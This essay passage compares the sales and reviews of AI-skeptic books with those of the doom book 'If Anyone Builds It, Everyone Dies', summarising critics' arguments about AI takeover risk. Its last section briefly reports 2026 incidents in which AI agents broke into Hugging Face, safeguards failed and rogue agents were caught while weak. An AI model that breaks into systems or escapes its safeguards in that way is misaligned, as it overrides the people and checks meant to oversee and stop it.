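The book sold well for a university press. About a week after publication, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter's *FAQ about the book and our writing* that it had sold about 8,000 copies. They didn't say whether the figure included e-books, sales abroad or orders placed before publication, so it isn't directly comparable with BookScan's. If BookScan had recorded 8,000 hardcover sales in the week ending 27 September 2025, the book would have ranked 13th.

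By 23 March 2026 it had 2,126 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. They averaged 3.9 out of 5, and about 70 percent were four or five stars. The number of ratings shows that it found an audience, but not how many people bought it.

The table sets out what is known about each book. "Not checked" means only that, and is not a sign of poor sales.

| Book | Publisher | Place on lists | Sales figure | Best-of-year lists and prizes |
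|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Snake Oil* | Princeton (university) | None found | About 8,000 in roughly a week | *Nature*, Publishers Weekly, Bloomberg, *USA Today*; shortlisted for a getAbstract award |
| *Taming Silicon Valley* | MIT Press (university) | Not checked | Not checked | *The New Yorker* |
| *The AI Con* | Harper; The Bodley Head (commercial) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
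| *Rebooting AI*, *More Everything Forever*, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* | Pantheon; Basic Books; MCD and Verso (commercial) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | Harvard (university) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Little, Brown; The Bodley Head (commercial) | *New York Times*: 8th in hardcover, 7th combined; Publishers Weekly: 13th | No figure found | *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian*, Booklist, Audible |

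Princeton Engineering is the source for the year-end lists that included *AI Snake Oil*, and Penguin Random House, which distributes Marcus's book, is the source for its selection by *The New Yorker*. Most of the honours for the doom book are listed in its publisher's description on Apple Books, and MIRI reports the one from Audible.

The type of publisher also affects how a book is checked and how long it takes to come out. Narayanan and Kapoor submitted their first full version of *AI Snake Oil* in September 2023, a year before readers could buy it. Princeton sent the manuscript to six outside reviewers, who returned more than 30 pages of comments. The review probably caught some errors, but AI changes a lot in a year.

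### What reviewers made of the skeptical books

Trade magazines, which help shops and libraries decide what to order, liked the three skeptical books of 2024 and 2025 whose reviews are easiest to trace. Kirkus gave a star, its mark of special merit, to *Taming Silicon Valley* and *AI Snake Oil* (the bookseller Akademika quotes the latter review). Library Journal gave a star to *The AI Con*. Publishers Weekly was slightly less enthusiastic about *AI Snake Oil*, calling it "a capable examination of AI's limitations". Much of this praise survives in extracts chosen by authors and publishers, so it is better evidence of what reviewers liked than of how many had doubts.

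Reviewers of *The AI Con* liked its humour. In extracts on the *Reviews* page of the book's own website, *Kirkus* calls it "refreshingly contrarian" and *The Guardian* calls its authors "refreshingly sarcastic". The *Los Angeles Review of Books* says much of the book's force depends on its tone. *Library Journal*'s full review praises the authors for explaining why generative AI has never lived up to its reputation, but doesn't examine whether that claim is true.

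*The New York Review of Books* claimed that language models "lack the ability to make mental models of the world", though the Othello experiment, in which a model built its own map of the board, had already given reason to doubt this. *New Scientist*'s reviewer considered many of the arguments about social harm correct even if AI is more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest. This judgement is fairer, because a badly run helpline hurts its callers however capable the best models are.

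Critics mostly treated *Taming Silicon Valley* as a political argument. *The New Yorker* and Politico both called it a polemic, and the *Los Angeles Review of Books* recommended it to people unfamiliar with the main concerns about generative AI. In the extracts reprinted by its distributor, reviewers repeat Marcus's warnings and praise his style, but none checks whether AI-made disinformation has changed many minds. Michael Rosen, unusually, pressed Marcus for evidence in the Washington Free Beacon.

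*AI Snake Oil* won praise for being clear and measured. *Nature*'s reviewer called it "one of the best on this controversial subject", and Shaastra's *Good AI, bad AI* found it serious "despite the clickbait title". The Science News reviewer described searching Google for oceans in the solar system that aren't made of water. Its AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn known for its ocean of salt water. This one bad answer from 2024 illustrates the book's warning but is only weak evidence of how often such systems fail.

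In a Goodreads review, Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, called Narayanan and Kapoor's chapter on existential risk "masterful" but thought much of the rest of the book "deeply misguided". He mainly complained that they seldom compare AI with what people would use instead. For example, they criticise software that helps decide who gets bail without asking how well judges decide with little time and information.

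Furman is right that comparing the software with judges matters. Suppose software wrongly keeps 20 of every 100 defendants in jail and judges wrongly keep 30. The software is still unfair to the 20, but abolishing it would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that accuracy isn't everything, since a defendant can argue with a judge, but a reader needs both error rates to decide whether the software should be abolished.

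Furman applied the same test to pay. The book contrasts Kenyan workers who label data for $1.46 to $3.74 an hour with engineers who earn nearly a million dollars a year. He called this "pure demagoguery" and said the Kenyans' pay should be compared with that of other jobs open to them. That comparison would show whether the work makes them better off, but not whether a company worth $80 billion could afford to pay them more. Furman also disclosed that he had asked Claude to edit the review lightly, and that it might have made changes he didn't love.

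Among other Goodreads reviewers, one with a technical background regretted the lack of any deep discussion of how models reason or why current designs might not lead to AGI. Another objected that the authors were cheerful about generative AI and didn't discuss its environmental costs.

### What reviewers made of the doom book

MIRI concedes that journalists' reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were "often polarized". David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future should read it. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared reading it to being trapped with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Wikipedia's article on the book reports both reviews. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended it to general readers, though both were less certain than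 the authors. Marcus had mixed feelings about the book, and Becker criticized it harshly.

Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*, wrote mostly about style and politics. He said the parables at the start of each chapter "have all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". He also raised a serious objection to the book's remedy, a treaty that governments would enforce by military strikes if necessary. He doubted that China would stand by if the United States bombed a data centre in North Korea, so enforcing the treaty might start a nuclear war. Transformer's *Book Review* partly answers this by pointing out that the threat of force implicitly backs every international agreement. But few agreements require nuclear powers to tolerate attacks near their borders.

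Reviewers who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of AI examined their argument most closely. Clara Collier, in Asterisk, accepts that AI might take over the world but thinks the book fails to show that it will. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier replies that this is true only if AI leaps so far ahead that nothing people learn from earlier systems still applies, and the book covers that leap in two sentences. Yudkowsky has answered that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Collier is right that his certainty depends on one, because with gradual progress people could make mistakes on weaker systems and learn from them.

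Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky's conclusion had stayed the same while his reasons changed. The book says that AI will have alien goals because developers grow it instead of designing it. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand, and predicted alien goals anyway. This suggests that the way developers build today's models isn't what convinced him, though it doesn't refute him, since two different methods can lead to the same danger.

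The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that the book relies on two premises it barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals. The other is that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense. After finishing the book, the reviewer was still unsure whether developers could safely shape what an AI wants, but she concluded that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

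Transformer's reviewer also agreed with the warning but was disappointed by the book. He complained of "painful prose" and five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl, and wanted more about recent experiments in which the dangers it warned of had begun to appear. He asked why a superintelligence would wipe people out when people keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. This is a good answer about indifference, but it doesn't explain why everyone would die.

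These reviewers tested the doom book's reasoning more thoroughly than most reviewers tested the skeptics' claims about AI, partly because there is little else to discuss in a prediction of extinction and partly because specialists had argued with Yudkowsky for years. Praise is weak evidence of which side is right, since *The Guardian* admired both *The AI Con* and the doom book. The Bodley Head published both in Britain.

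### Did the incidents of 2026 change the reception?

The reviews of the doom book described above date from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't show whether the incidents changed critics' minds. The bookseller The Nile gave 17 September 2026 as the paperback's release date, but there is no clear evidence that critics have reconsidered the book since.

Some of the original criticisms have held up better than others. Ball complained that the authors never explained why safeguards would fail. Some did fail in 2026, though largely because of carelessness. Transformer's reviewer asked for real cases, and many more now exist. Collier's objection has held up best, since people discovered the rogue agents while they were still weak enough to stop, and researchers have been learning from them.
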